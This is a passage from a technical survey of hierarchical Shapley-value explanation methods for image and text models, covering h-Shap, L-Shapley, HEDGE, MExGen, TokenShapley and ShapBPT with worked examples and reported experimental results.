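The tasks suited h-Shap, since all three labels follow the OR rule. The F1 score also favours a map that marks a few compact blocks and leaves the rest at exactly zero. In a comparison on the cross images, Teneggi and colleagues gave the Partition explainer budgets of 500, 64, 32 and 16 runs, and counted a pixel as highlighted if its score exceeded one millionth. The Partition explainer spreads leftover credit evenly over unfinished blocks, so even a tiny response from the network can make a whole block of background count as highlighted. A higher cut-off might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

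F1 only measures overlap with the object. The researchers also ran a deletion test, filling the deleted parts with the training average and tracking the network's output before it was converted to a probability. With h-Shap's rankings, the output either fell fastest or ended lowest. For the two sets of real photographs, the curves did not fall steadily, which the researchers attribute to networks that only partly follow the OR rule. All the methods passed a basic check, since their maps degraded when the researchers replaced the cross detector's trained weights with random ones.

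h-Shap can also explain a network with several classes, by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Teneggi and colleagues trained a second malaria network to detect both trophozoites and ring cells, another type of infected cell. In the two example images they show, the map for each class marked the right kind of cell.

### When the signal disappears

The OR assumption fails if a model needs two pieces of evidence together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if a goldfish's head and tail are both visible, with the head in the top-left quadrant and the tail in the top-right. In the first game, each of these quadrants scores 1/2, and the explainer searches both. But when it divides the top-left quadrant, the tail is masked, so all 16 outputs are 0 and it discards all four parts. The same happens in the top-right quadrant, where the head is masked.

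After 48 runs, no block remains and the map is empty. The classifier's output for the full picture is 1, and the exact Shapley values are 1/2 for the head and 1/2 for the tail. Given enough runs, the Partition explainer would find both, because it also divides the head's region while the tail is visible. h-Shap needs few runs because it skips these tests. A user could detect this failure by looking for a quadrant that has a clearly positive score but whose parts all score zero.

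A less extreme interaction weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. In the original goldfish example, the head raises the probability by 0.2 on its own but by 0.7 when the tail and the water are visible. A search inside the head's quadrant divides only the 0.2 among the quadrant's parts, so their scores may fall below an absolute threshold.

The same problem arises if the minimum size is too small. Teneggi and colleagues found that h-Shap marked an infected cell correctly when the blocks were somewhat smaller than the cell, but the map failed when they were much smaller. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels contains too little of the cell for the network to recognise it. They suggest trying successively smaller blocks until the map fails. This needs no extra runs, because a search for small blocks passes through the larger ones anyway. Few image classifiers can recognise an object from one pixel, so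 the exact result for single pixels is mainly theoretical.

Objects that lie across a quadrant border cause another error. If a cell sits at the centre of the image, the first cut divides it into quarters. The network may recognise the cell only when several quarters are visible, and then the signal disappears in the second round. Teneggi and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because the explainer can shift the grid several times and average the resulting maps, which is called cycle spinning. The code includes this as "cycle h-Shap", and the example from Sulam Group combines four shift distances with eight directions. One of the distances is zero, so there are 25 different grids, and the amount of computation rises accordingly.

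They left hierarchies that follow the content of the image to future work, a problem that Zhou and colleagues later addressed with O-Shap.

### Finding bleeds in brain scans

A computed tomography (CT) scan of the head consists of about 35 image slices. Doctors classify the scan as positive if at least one slice shows bleeding, so its label is by definition an OR over the slices. Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022) used this fact in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*. They used a dataset of 21,784 scans to train one network with a label for every slice and another with a single label per scan, then tested whether the second could still locate the bleeding.

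The researchers first used h-Shap to find the slices with bleeding. The explainer repeatedly halves the stack of slices, which takes four runs of the network per game. It can leave slices out instead of filling them in, because the network accepts any number of slices. If $k$ of $r$ slices show bleeding, each of those $k$ slices has a Shapley value of $1/k$, so the researchers selected slices with a score of at least $1/r$. Selecting slices this way, or by the network's own attention weights, was about as accurate as using a network trained with a label for every slice.

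They then applied cycle h-Shap within the selected slices, with three shift distances and 12 directions, or 36 searches per slice. They compared the resulting maps with radiologists' annotations on 1,162 slices from one outside dataset and 130 from another. They also ran Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a network's gradients to find the regions that support a class. Neither explainer was consistently better across the types of bleeding and the two datasets, whichever network they explained. The numerical comparison in the earlier experiments did not include Grad-CAM, so h-Shap's lead there was only over LIME and the other Shapley-based methods.

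### Shapley scores and statistical tests

A Shapley map does not indicate how large a score must be before a reader can trust it. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) address this in *SHAP-XRT*, which connects each marginal contribution to a statistical test. For a feature $j$ and a coalition $C$, the hypothesis is that revealing $j$ makes no difference to the distribution of the output when the hidden features take random values. The tester runs the model once with $j$ visible and $K$ times with $j$ hidden, then calculates

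$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of hidden runs with at least as high an output}}{K+1}.$$

A small p-value is evidence that $j$ raises the output. Let $\gamma_{j,C}$ be the average marginal contribution of $j$ to $C$. For outputs between 0 and 1 and a large $K$, the expected p-value is at most $1 - \gamma_{j,C}$. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a nonnegative quantity is at least 1 is no greater than its average. Here the quantity is 1 minus the random contribution, and it is at least 1 exactly when revealing $j$ does not raise the output. If the average contribution is negative, the expected p-value is at least $\gamma_{j,C}^2$.

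The Shapley value $\phi_j$ gives a similar bound for a combined test of the hypothesis that $j$ makes no difference to any coalition. The test's expected p-value is at most $2(1-\phi_j)$ when $K$ is large, so $\phi_j$ must be at least 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of at most 0.05.

Teneggi and colleagues extended h-Shap's code to run these tests on malaria smears, with the four quadrants as players. In one smear, only one quadrant contained an infected cell. It scored about 1, and all eight of its tests rejected the hypothesis. In another smear, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each scored about 0.5. Each of these quadrants raises the output only when the other is hidden, which happens in four of the eight coalitions. For the quadrant the researchers examined, those four tests rejected the hypothesis and the other four did not. The combined bound is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, which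 is uninformative even though the quadrant affects the output.

This follows from the OR rule, which gives each relevant region a lower score when there are more of them. With ten infected regions, each scores 0.1, even though any one would be enough for a positive result. A low Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that a region is unimportant.

The malaria example demonstrates the tests only in a limited way, because the researchers filled hidden quadrants with one average image instead of random draws. All $K$ hidden runs therefore give the same output, and the p-value depends only on whether revealing the quadrant raised the output, however slightly.

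## Words, phrases and passages as players, from 2018 to 2026

Text is already divided into words by spaces, sentences by full stops, and passages by blank lines. But tokenizers split many words into two or more tokens, so an explainer that treats tokens as players can hide one piece of a word and leave the rest visible.

### Pieces of words

Suppose a review calls a waiter "not unhelpful", and the tokenizer splits the phrase into "not", "un" and "helpful". A model rates the visible text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

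| Visible tokens | Rating |
|---|---|
| helpful | 1 |
| not helpful | −1 |
| unhelpful | −1 |
| not unhelpful | 1 |
| any set without "helpful" | 0 |

With tokens as players, each of the three tokens has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two in "unhelpful" sum to 2/3. With whole words as players, "not" scores 1 and "unhelpful" scores 0, because "unhelpful" lowers the rating by 1 on its own and raises it by 1 after "not". The summed token score is higher because it includes runs in which only "helpful" is left of "unhelpful", which can't happen when whole words are the players.

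The players do not have to match the model's input units. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) used words as the players to explain a network that takes single characters as input.

The explainer also needs a way to hide a word. Deleting the word may join the words around it into a new phrase. For example, deleting "bad but" from "not bad but good" leaves "not good". Substituting a padding or mask token keeps the other words in place, but the model's output may be unpredictable if such tokens were rare in its training data. Substituting a plausible word keeps the text fluent, but may restore the information that was supposed to be hidden. If "waste" is hidden in "a complete waste of time", a language model will probably fill the gap with "waste" again, which makes the word seem unimportant.

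### Neighbouring words: L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Even with whole words as players, a long review has far too many coalitions to evaluate. L-Shapley and C-Shapley reduce the number by assuming that a word interacts mainly with the words around it.

Let $N_k(i)$ contain word $i$ and all words at most $k$ positions away. L-Shapley, short for local Shapley, is the Shapley value of $i$ in a game that only these words play:

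$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N_k(i)|} \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq N_k(i)\\ i \in T}} \binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1} \bigl[v(T) - v(T \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

As written, the formula hides every word outside the window. A window of $2k+1$ words has $2^{2k+1}$ coalitions, half of which also belong to the previous word's window, so a text of $d$ words takes about $4^k d$ runs. For 300 words, that is 1,200 runs with one neighbour on each side and 4,800 with two.

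C-Shapley, short for connected Shapley, also leaves out coalitions with gaps. Chen, Song and colleagues give the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." To score "not", L-Shapley with a window of two or more words on each side runs the model on "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occurs in real text. C-Shapley uses only unbroken spans $U$ that contain the word:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \sum_{U} \frac{2}{|U|\,(|U|+1)\,(|U|+2)} \bigl[v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

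The weight is the probability that, if the words arrive in random order, the rest of $U$ arrives before $i$ and the neighbouring word on each side of $U$ arrives after $i$. A span at the beginning or end of the text has only one such neighbour, so its weight should be larger, but the published formula does not adjust for this. In a two-word text, the weights for each word add up to 5/12 instead of 1. The number of runs grows with $k^2 d$ instead of $4^k d$.

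C-Shapley with an unlimited window and the correction at the edges is the Myerson value, a 1977 rule for players who can cooperate only if a network connects them. The Myerson value equals the Shapley value if separate spans have independent effects, meaning that the value of "It … heartwarming" is the sum of the values of its two parts.

Chen, Song and colleagues also bound the error in a more general setting. If the words outside the window carry at most a small amount of information $\varepsilon$ about word $i$ beyond what its neighbours carry, the expected error is at most $4\varepsilon$ for L-Shapley and $6\varepsilon$ for C-Shapley. The C-Shapley bound also requires a similar condition for separate spans. The theorem assumes that $v$ averages over likely values of the hidden words, but the experiments replace them with padding. The theorem is also not useful when distant words interact.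 In "not at all good", a window of one word on each side never contains both "not" and "good", so "not" may score close to zero.

The researchers tested both methods on three classifiers, allowing four model runs per word, or about 1,300 for an average film review. They masked the highest-scoring words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on a convolutional network for film reviews, and both methods beat LIME, Kernel SHAP and sampled orders on the character network, which sorts news articles. The third classifier was an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence and carries information forward. A version of C-Shapley that fits a regression to all spans of up to four words did best on the LSTM by a large margin. L-Shapley did poorly there, probably because its three-word window was too short for the phrases the LSTM had learned.

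### Building phrases upwards

L-Shapley and C-Shapley score single words. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduces agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which assembles single words into phrases and scores whole phrases. These scores are not Shapley values, and computing them requires no masking.

To score a phrase, ACD runs the complete text through the network and splits every internal value into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase and a remainder $\gamma$. A layer with weights $W$ acts on each part separately, and its constant term $b$ is shared in proportion to the size of the results:

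$$\beta_{\text{new}} = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.$$

The value of $\beta$ at the output is the phrase's score. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the model once, but requires access to the network's internals.

ACD starts by scoring every word. It adds the highest-scoring words to the tree, then tries to extend each one by the word before or after it. It prioritizes extensions that raise the score a lot and continues until the tree contains every word. A text of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ unbroken phrases, so an explainer that stores its results needs at most that many scores, or 210 for a 20-word sentence.

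In the toy example "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, which becomes negative when ACD adds "not". ACD's tree can also locate a model's mistake. An LSTM wrongly rated one review as positive, although it correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and the longer phrase that followed as negative. The error appeared only when ACD joined the two phrases.

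Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks by looking at explanations. One network was a damaged copy of the other, with 25% of its weights shuffled in the text experiment. On film reviews, the students chose correctly more often with ACD than with two methods that score single words. ACD also did better than the same phrase scores without a tree, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study supports the scores more strongly than the tree.

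### Splitting text where the interaction is weakest

HEDGE works from the top down. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and repeatedly cut one span into two. For each possible cut, the explainer measures how much the left part $L$ and the right part $R$ depend on each other:

$$v(S \cup L \cup R) - v(S \cup L) - v(S \cup R) + v(S).$$

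It averages this interaction over sets $S$ of neighbouring spans, with weights similar to Shapley's, and cuts where the result is lowest.

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for a positive review, with padding in place of the hidden words.

| Visible words | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| film | 0.5 |
| not bad | 0.8 |
| bad film | 0.1 |
| not bad film | 0.8 |

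A cut after "not" gives an interaction of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, and a cut after "bad" gives 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. HEDGE therefore splits off "film" and keeps "not bad" together. The published rule is to cut where the interaction is lowest, not where it is closest to zero, so HEDGE also tends to separate phrases that repeat each other, which have a negative interaction.

HEDGE's score for a span is the probability of the predicted class when only that span is visible, minus the highest probability of any other class. In the example, "not bad" scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while "not" scores −0.2 and "bad" scores −0.8. Unlike Shapley values, these scores do not have to sum to a particular total.

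Scoring the spans takes two runs per cut, so the number of runs for scoring grows linearly with the length of the text. Finding the cuts takes more runs, because the first step compares $n-1$ positions, the second $n-2$, and so on, for a total of $n(n-1)/2$. With two neighbouring spans, each comparison takes up to 16 runs, although many of them recur.

Chen, Zheng and Ji tested HEDGE on two sets of film reviews with an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, a transformer. They deleted the fifth of the words ranked highest by each method and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The fall was largest for HEDGE in all six combinations of dataset and network. For BERT on the longer reviews, it was 0.41, compared with 0.36 for Shapley values from sampled orders, 0.35 for L-Shapley and 0.06 for LIME.

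This test doesn't evaluate the tree, however, because it uses only the scores for single words, which would be the same with any tree. To test the phrases, the researchers took the top-scoring span of each text, scattered its words through the rest and measured how far the probability fell. On the LSTM, it fell by an average of 0.020 and 0.050 on the two datasets for HEDGE's phrases, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD's. On BERT, the average fall was more than 0.1 on both datasets, which suggests that BERT depends more on words staying together.

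HEDGE can only form unbroken phrases. *PE* (2024) lists this as a weakness and describes a 2023 method that removes the restriction as slow.

### SHAP's tree for text

SHAP's Partition explainer splits groups recursively and needs a tree before it starts. For text, it uses the tree that the library's text masker supplies, unless the user provides another. The masker builds this tree without running the model. It starts with single tokens and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring groups with the highest merge score.

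Pieces of one word get a large bonus, so they join first. Apostrophe endings, such as the "'t" in "don't", join next. The code subtracts points for joining groups across a comma or a connecting word such as "but", and more for joining them across the end of a sentence. It also subtracts a point for every token in the two groups, which favours joining small groups. The upper levels of the tree therefore tend to follow sentences and clauses, and the lowest levels follow words.

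Between those levels, the rules take little account of grammar. In "not a bad film", the code may pair "not" with "a" and "bad" with "film", so the first split separates the negation from the word it negates. HEDGE found that BERT treats "not a bad" as a unit in a similar review, but SHAP's tree is the same for every model.

Words with more tokens also get more credit when the budget runs out, because the leftover credit is split equally among a group's tokens. A three-token word gets three times as much of it as a one-token word.

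### Turning a generated answer into a number

Unlike a classifier, which outputs probabilities, a chatbot outputs text, so the explainer has to convert that text into a number before it can compute marginal contributions. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this.

If the model reports its probabilities, the explainer can keep the original answer $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after seeing only the parts in $S$:

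$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x_S).$$

Here $x_S$ is the masked input. One pass is enough because the model does not have to write a new answer. SHAP's Partition explainer instead computes a separate set of scores for each answer token. By the additivity axiom, the sum of these sets explains the sum of the log probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the average.

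Some commercial models return only text. For these, the explainer has the model write a new answer for each masked input and measures how similar it is to the original answer. It can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, or ask a second model whether one answer implies the other. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores from log probabilities performed best across different ways of measuring the change. When only text was available, BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the two answers token by token, came closest to them.

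In *TokenSHAP*, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) treat tokens or longer substrings as players and delete the hidden ones. They use a simpler measure, which compares the words in the model's answers to the full and shortened prompts and gives rare words more weight. This measure can miss a reversal of meaning. With plain word counts, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.89, while "the drug is safe" and "it causes no harm" have a similarity of 0.

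TokenSHAP's scores are also not quite Shapley values. For each token, TokenSHAP averages the similarity over all tested prompts that contain the token and subtracts the average over those that do not. If it tested every coalition, the difference would be the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. For the goldfish picture, the Banzhaf values are 0.375 for the head, 0.275 for the tail and 0.075 for the water, compared with Shapley values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.725 instead of 0.8, and TokenSHAP rescales its scores at the end.

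In practice, the explainer tests every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of others. The published pseudocode takes the smaller of two numbers where it seems to need the larger, so as printed it never draws the random sample. It then ranks the tokens in the same order as removing them one at a time would.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.019 when a language model guessed the importance of each word. Random scores should give a difference close to zero, but they gave 0.017, so much of TokenSHAP's lead may be noise.

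### From passages to sentences to words

A chatbot that answers questions from retrieved documents may read thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the answer. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first scores whole passages, then the sentences in passages that score above a threshold, and finally the words in the highest-scoring sentences. It replaces each hidden token with a padding token.

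One explainer treats the input tokens as voters that elect an answer, and counts only the contributions that make an answer more likely. This lets it handle answers that aren't specified in advance, but the scores no longer add up to the output. In the "not unhelpful" example, dropping the negative contributions would give each token 2/3, for a total of 2 instead of 1.

TextGenSHAP mostly concerns speed. Many masked inputs produce an answer the model has already given, so the explainer guesses that answer and the model checks it in one pass instead of generating it token by token. With ten documents and 100 random orders, ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on two sizes of T5. The hierarchy and the guessing reduced this to about an hour or less, and with ten orders, explaining the larger model's answer took five minutes. For one type of model that encodes each passage separately,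 computing passage scores took less than ten seconds because the explainer can reuse the encoded passages.

Enouen and colleagues used the passage scores to re-rank the results of a search system. On the Natural Questions dataset, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5. Ranking by the model's attention weights gave almost the same result, 88.4. On a second dataset, MIRACL, re-ranking lowered the area from 80.2 to 77.3. The researchers attribute the drop to missing labels, and found a gain of about two points after adding labels automatically.

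Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a similar approach in their framework, MExGen. A language parser divides the input into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, and the user can exclude parts such as punctuation or the question itself. The explainer scores the sentences, splits the most important ones, and then scores the resulting mixture of sentences and smaller units. Suppose a text has 20 sentences of 20 words each, and the explainer runs the model ten times per unit. Scoring all 400 words would take 4,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and a second round with one sentence divided into words takes 390.

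MExGen's second round is a new calculation with different players. Unlike SHAP's Partition explainer, it does not make the scores of the words add up to the score their sentence had in the first round.

One of MExGen's algorithms, L-SHAP, adapts L-Shapley but leaves all text outside the window visible instead of hiding it, and hides only units inside the window. The difference matters if two sentences far apart both affect the answer. The table gives the scores of both sentences, scaled so that the largest possible score is 1.

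| The model needs | Shapley value | L-Shapley as published in 2018 | L-SHAP in MExGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| either sentence | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| both sentences | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

If a document states the same fact in two distant sentences, L-SHAP may give both a score near zero, and the explainer would then not split either sentence into words.

MExGen's other main algorithm, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does but hides only a few units at a time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared C-LIME and L-SHAP with SHAP's Partition explainer on summaries and short answers, giving Partition at least as many runs. They measured the area under the curve as they hid the top-ranked fifth of the tokens. C-LIME and L-SHAP both did better than Partition in all five combinations of model and dataset. C-LIME's lead was largest on news summaries by a small model (14.7 against 10.7) and smallest on those by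 a larger one (31.7 against 30.7). Part of the lead may come from the algorithms rather than the linguistic units, because MExGen and Partition differ in both.

In a survey from the same study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared two explanations of the same summary, one with sentence scores only and one with some sentences divided further. They showed no significant preference for either. This gives little reason to divide sentences further by default, although preferences do not show which explanation is more faithful.

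*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses the two-round procedure. It applies L-SHAP to three models with seven or eight billion parameters and divides only the top-ranked sentence into words, so if an answer combines facts from two sentences, the explanation shows the important words in only one of them.

### Adding token scores into sentence scores

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes an exact Shapley value for every token of the context and sums these values to score a sentence. Despite the similar name, the method has little in common with TokenSHAP, and it never runs the language model on a masked text.

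The explainer uses a nearest-neighbour predictor to define the game. It stores each context token with a hidden state, the list of numbers by which a network represents the text before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it takes the hidden state just before that token and finds the most similar stored states. A coalition is worth 1 if its nearest neighbours vote for the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute exact Shapley values for this kind of game quickly. The time grows with the square of the number of tokens, or only linearly if the predictor uses a single neighbour, as in the experiments.

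Suppose the model answered "1912", and three context tokens have similar hidden states. The nearest is "1912" in the first sentence, followed by "1915" and another "1912" in the second. A coalition is worth 1 if its nearest member is "1912".

| Token | Sentence | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 (nearest) | first | 5/6 |
| 1915 | second | −1/6 |
| 1912 (farthest) | second | 1/3 |

The summed scores are 5/6 for the first sentence and 1/6 for the second. With whole sentences as players, the scores would be 1 and 0, because the nearest member of the second sentence is "1915". Here the summed scores reflect that the second sentence also contains the right year. Summing also takes little computation, since the token values are already exact.

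Xiao and colleagues also add up the scores over all tokens in the answer, so a sentence can score far above 1. In one example, the sentence that gives Tom Brady's record number of wins scored 16.8. A sentence about an earlier record came second with 2.83, probably because its wording resembles the answer's.

TokenShapley is good at finding the source of particular words. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, it chose the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states directly. It did less well at finding the sentences whose removal most affects the model's output. Deleting the top-ranked sentences behind news summaries lowered the log probability of the summary by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a linear model to 64 samples in which whole sentences are hidden at random.

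In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared these two methods and two others on the same segments of text. They changed TokenShapley by setting negative token scores to zero before adding them. In the example above, this raises the second sentence's score from 1/6 to 1/3, and the total from 1 to 7/6. Negative scores no longer offset positive ones, and a sentence with many irrelevant tokens is not penalized for them.

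The scores from this version of TokenShapley poorly predicted the effect of removing different sets of segments. On a measure where 1 is the best result, TokenShapley reached 0.12 and ContextCite 0.87 with Llama 3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several places. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours methods that work by removing text, and the changes to TokenShapley may also have contributed to its low result. Still, a Shapley explanation of a nearest-neighbour predictor describes the language model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

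Another method in the comparison, TracLLM, searches for relevant passages by repeatedly halving the context and keeping the best parts. It scores each part by the larger of two values, the part's effect when it is the only text visible and twice its effect when it alone is hidden. This covers both rows of the earlier table. The first effect is large if either of two sentences is enough, and the second is large if the model needs both. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked segments were enough for a correct answer and whether the model failed without them. TracLLM had the best combined result in seven of nine settings.

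Finally, they trained the models on half of the segments and repeated the explanations. All four methods ranked the segments differently afterwards, with an average agreement between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. ContextCite, TracLLM and a fourth method, AttriBoT, which all remove text, gave lower scores after the training, because a model that has learned a fact can answer even when the text stating it is removed. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

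## Hierarchies built from image content: ShapBPT and O-Shap in 2026

The Partition explainer and h-Shap cut every image along straight lines, regardless of where its objects are. Two methods from 2026 also use nested groups of pixels, but base the group borders on the image's content. ShapBPT builds its hierarchy from colour and shape, without running the model. O-Shap starts from edges in the image, then uses the model's outputs to choose which regions to join.

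### Merging pixels into a tree

ShapBPT's hierarchy is a binary partition tree, a structure developed for the multimedia standard MPEG-7. The program starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance between them. Reducing an image of $n$ pixels to one region takes $n-1$ merges, or 50,175 for a 224 by 224 image. The explainer then uses the tree from the top down, so each split undoes one merge, as described in ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*.

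Rashid and colleagues define the distance between regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ as

$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{pr}}.$$

All three quantities describe the region the merge would create. The colour term is the squared difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, summed over the channels. The area is the number of pixels, and pr is the perimeter.

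Suppose a greyscale image is a strip of four pixels with brightness 10, 12, 15 and 60. The first three show a fish and the last shows water.

| Possible merge | Brightness range | Area | Perimeter | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 19.6 |
| pixels 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 44.1 |
| pixels 3 and 4 | 45 | 2 | 6 | 9,920 |
| pixels 1 and 2 (merged) with pixel 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 212 |

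The program merges pixels 1 and 2, then adds pixel 3, because 212 is far below 9,920. Pixel 4 joins last, so the explainer's first split separates the fish from the water. An axis-aligned tree would cut the fish between pixels 2 and 3.

If the model outputs 1 only when the whole fish is visible, ShapBPT gives the fish's three pixels 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. When the fish moves one pixel to the right, the scores move with it, whereas with the axis-aligned tree the highest score jumped to the other end of the object. The scores are still unequal, although each pixel's Shapley value is 1/3. They also depend on tiny differences in colour. If the second pixel had a brightness of 13 instead of 12, it would merge with the third pixel first, and the first pixel would get the 1/2.

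The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. Without it, a large region could keep absorbing small neighbours one at a time, producing a long chain of splits. The term has no effect inside a patch of identical pixels, such as an overexposed sky, because a colour range of zero makes the product zero.

### Why fewer cuts matter

ShapBPT allocates its runs in the same way as the Partition explainer, so each extra level of a balanced tree still takes about four times as many runs as the one before. ShapBPT saves runs by reaching the relevant region in fewer cuts. If a fish is a single region two cuts below the root, its exact score takes 8 runs. Suppose an axis-aligned tree needs six cuts to reach blocks small enough to trace the fish's outline. An exact score for one of these blocks takes 128 runs, and exact scores for all 64 take 2,732.

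Rashid and colleagues argue that axis-aligned trees take too many cuts to reach the relevant regions, while fixed superpixels cannot be divided further.

Rashid and colleagues state on their software package's page that the method assumes image features roughly mark out the regions the model uses. Where they do not, the explainer can keep splitting regions, but its budget of model runs keeps it from reaching single pixels in practice. Most pixels of a 224 by 224 image lie about 16 levels down in a balanced tree, where one exact score takes 131,072 runs. A budget of 1,000 runs allows an exact score at depth 8 but not at depth 9. If the program merges a dark fin with the shadow beside it early on, the explainer can separate them only by splitting down to that merge, which may be far deeper than its budget allows.

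### Seven tasks and three budgets

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven combinations of model and dataset. Four of these used ImageNet-S50, which contains photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with a precise outline of each object.

| Dataset | Images | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | ResNet50, a convolutional network | classify photographs |
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | ideal linear model | measure how much of the object is visible |
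| ImageNet-S50 | 621 | SwinViT, a vision transformer | classify photographs |
| ImageNet-S50 | 593 | ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | classify photographs |
| MS-COCO | 274 | Yolo11s | detect objects |
| CelebA | 400 | convolutional network | recognise brown hair and eyeglasses |
| MVTec | 280 | VAE-GAN, which reconstructs images | find defects in hazelnuts |

The number of CelebA images is uncertain, because the appendix also gives 106 and 436.

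ShapBPT, the axis-aligned tree and LIME each had budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. LIME used one quickshift superpixel for every five runs, a small sample compared with its defaults, which typically give about 17 runs per superpixel. The comparison also included five gradient-based methods, such as Grad-CAM, where the model allowed them.

The researchers measured insertion, deletion and two kinds of overlap with the object's outline. The first is the highest intersection over union (IoU) at any threshold. The second is the area under the curve of IoU as the highlighted share of the image grows from 0 to 1. Even a perfect map has an area below 1. If the object fills a fraction $g$ of the image, that map's area is $g/2 - g\ln g$, which is 0.47 for an object that fills a quarter.

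Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT did better than the axis-aligned tree on all four measures, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs. On SwinViT, it came first on every measure, while the other methods' maps spread over the background. Vision transformers tolerate missing pieces well, so hiding one small block may hardly change the output, and hiding larger connected regions may give a clearer signal.

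The exception was ResNet50, where the axis-aligned tree scored slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion but worse on deletion. A few rectangles over a distinctive part of an object may be enough for the network to recognise it, in which case a clean outline brings no advantage. Grad-CAM also came close to ShapBPT on both overlap measures in this experiment.

Rashid and colleagues ran an analysis of variance for each measure and task to check whether the differences were due to chance. Every test rejected the hypothesis that all methods had the same average, which shows that at least one method differs from the others, but not that ShapBPT beats any particular other method. The tests also treat the scores as independent samples, although every method explained the same images.

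### A model with a known answer

The ideal linear model is not a trained network. Its output is the visible share of the outlined object $G$:

$$v(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

Each pixel of the object therefore has a Shapley value of $1/|G|$, and every other pixel has zero. ShapBPT did better than the axis-aligned tree at every budget. In a test of budgets from 100 to 2,000 in steps of 100, the axis-aligned tree needed far more runs to reach similar results.

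Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased because the model is linear, which does remove any doubt about what the model uses. But a linear model has no interactions, so both trees would give exactly the same scores with unlimited runs. The experiment therefore measures only how quickly each tree stops spreading credit across the object's border. If half of a block lies on the object and the block has not yet been split further, all its pixels receive half the correct score for an object pixel. A tree that follows colour edges has fewer such blocks when the model uses an object with visible edges. The result would be weaker evidence of how the trees compare on a model that relied on, for example, a faint texture across the whole picture.

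The hazelnut task may be similar. The VAE-GAN reconstructs each picture, and the difference from the original gives an error map. The explainer has to separate defects from noise in this map, and its value function is the map's mean squared error. ShapBPT did much better than LIME and the axis-aligned tree here, especially on the highest overlap. A squared error is a sum over pixels, so if the masks act on the error map, as the description suggests, each pixel's Shapley value is its own share of the error, and a user could read it directly from the map without an explainer. The benefit of ShapBPT would then be that stopping early averages out the noise within each region. *ShapBPT in Perspective* (Rashid and Amparore, 2026) returns to anomaly detection as a case study for engineers diagnosing vision systems in production.

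The researchers also removed terms from the distance formula, using 100 images, ResNet50 and a budget of 100.

| Distance | Change in area under the overlap curve | Change in highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| without perimeter | −2.65% | −3.78% |
| without colour | −12.61% | −24.40% |

Without colour, the program merges regions only by size and shape, so the tree no longer follows the image content. The results were worse without it, so colour does help to trace objects. The test did not include insertion or deletion, so it does not show how much colour helps to find what the network uses.

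### What 20 people preferred

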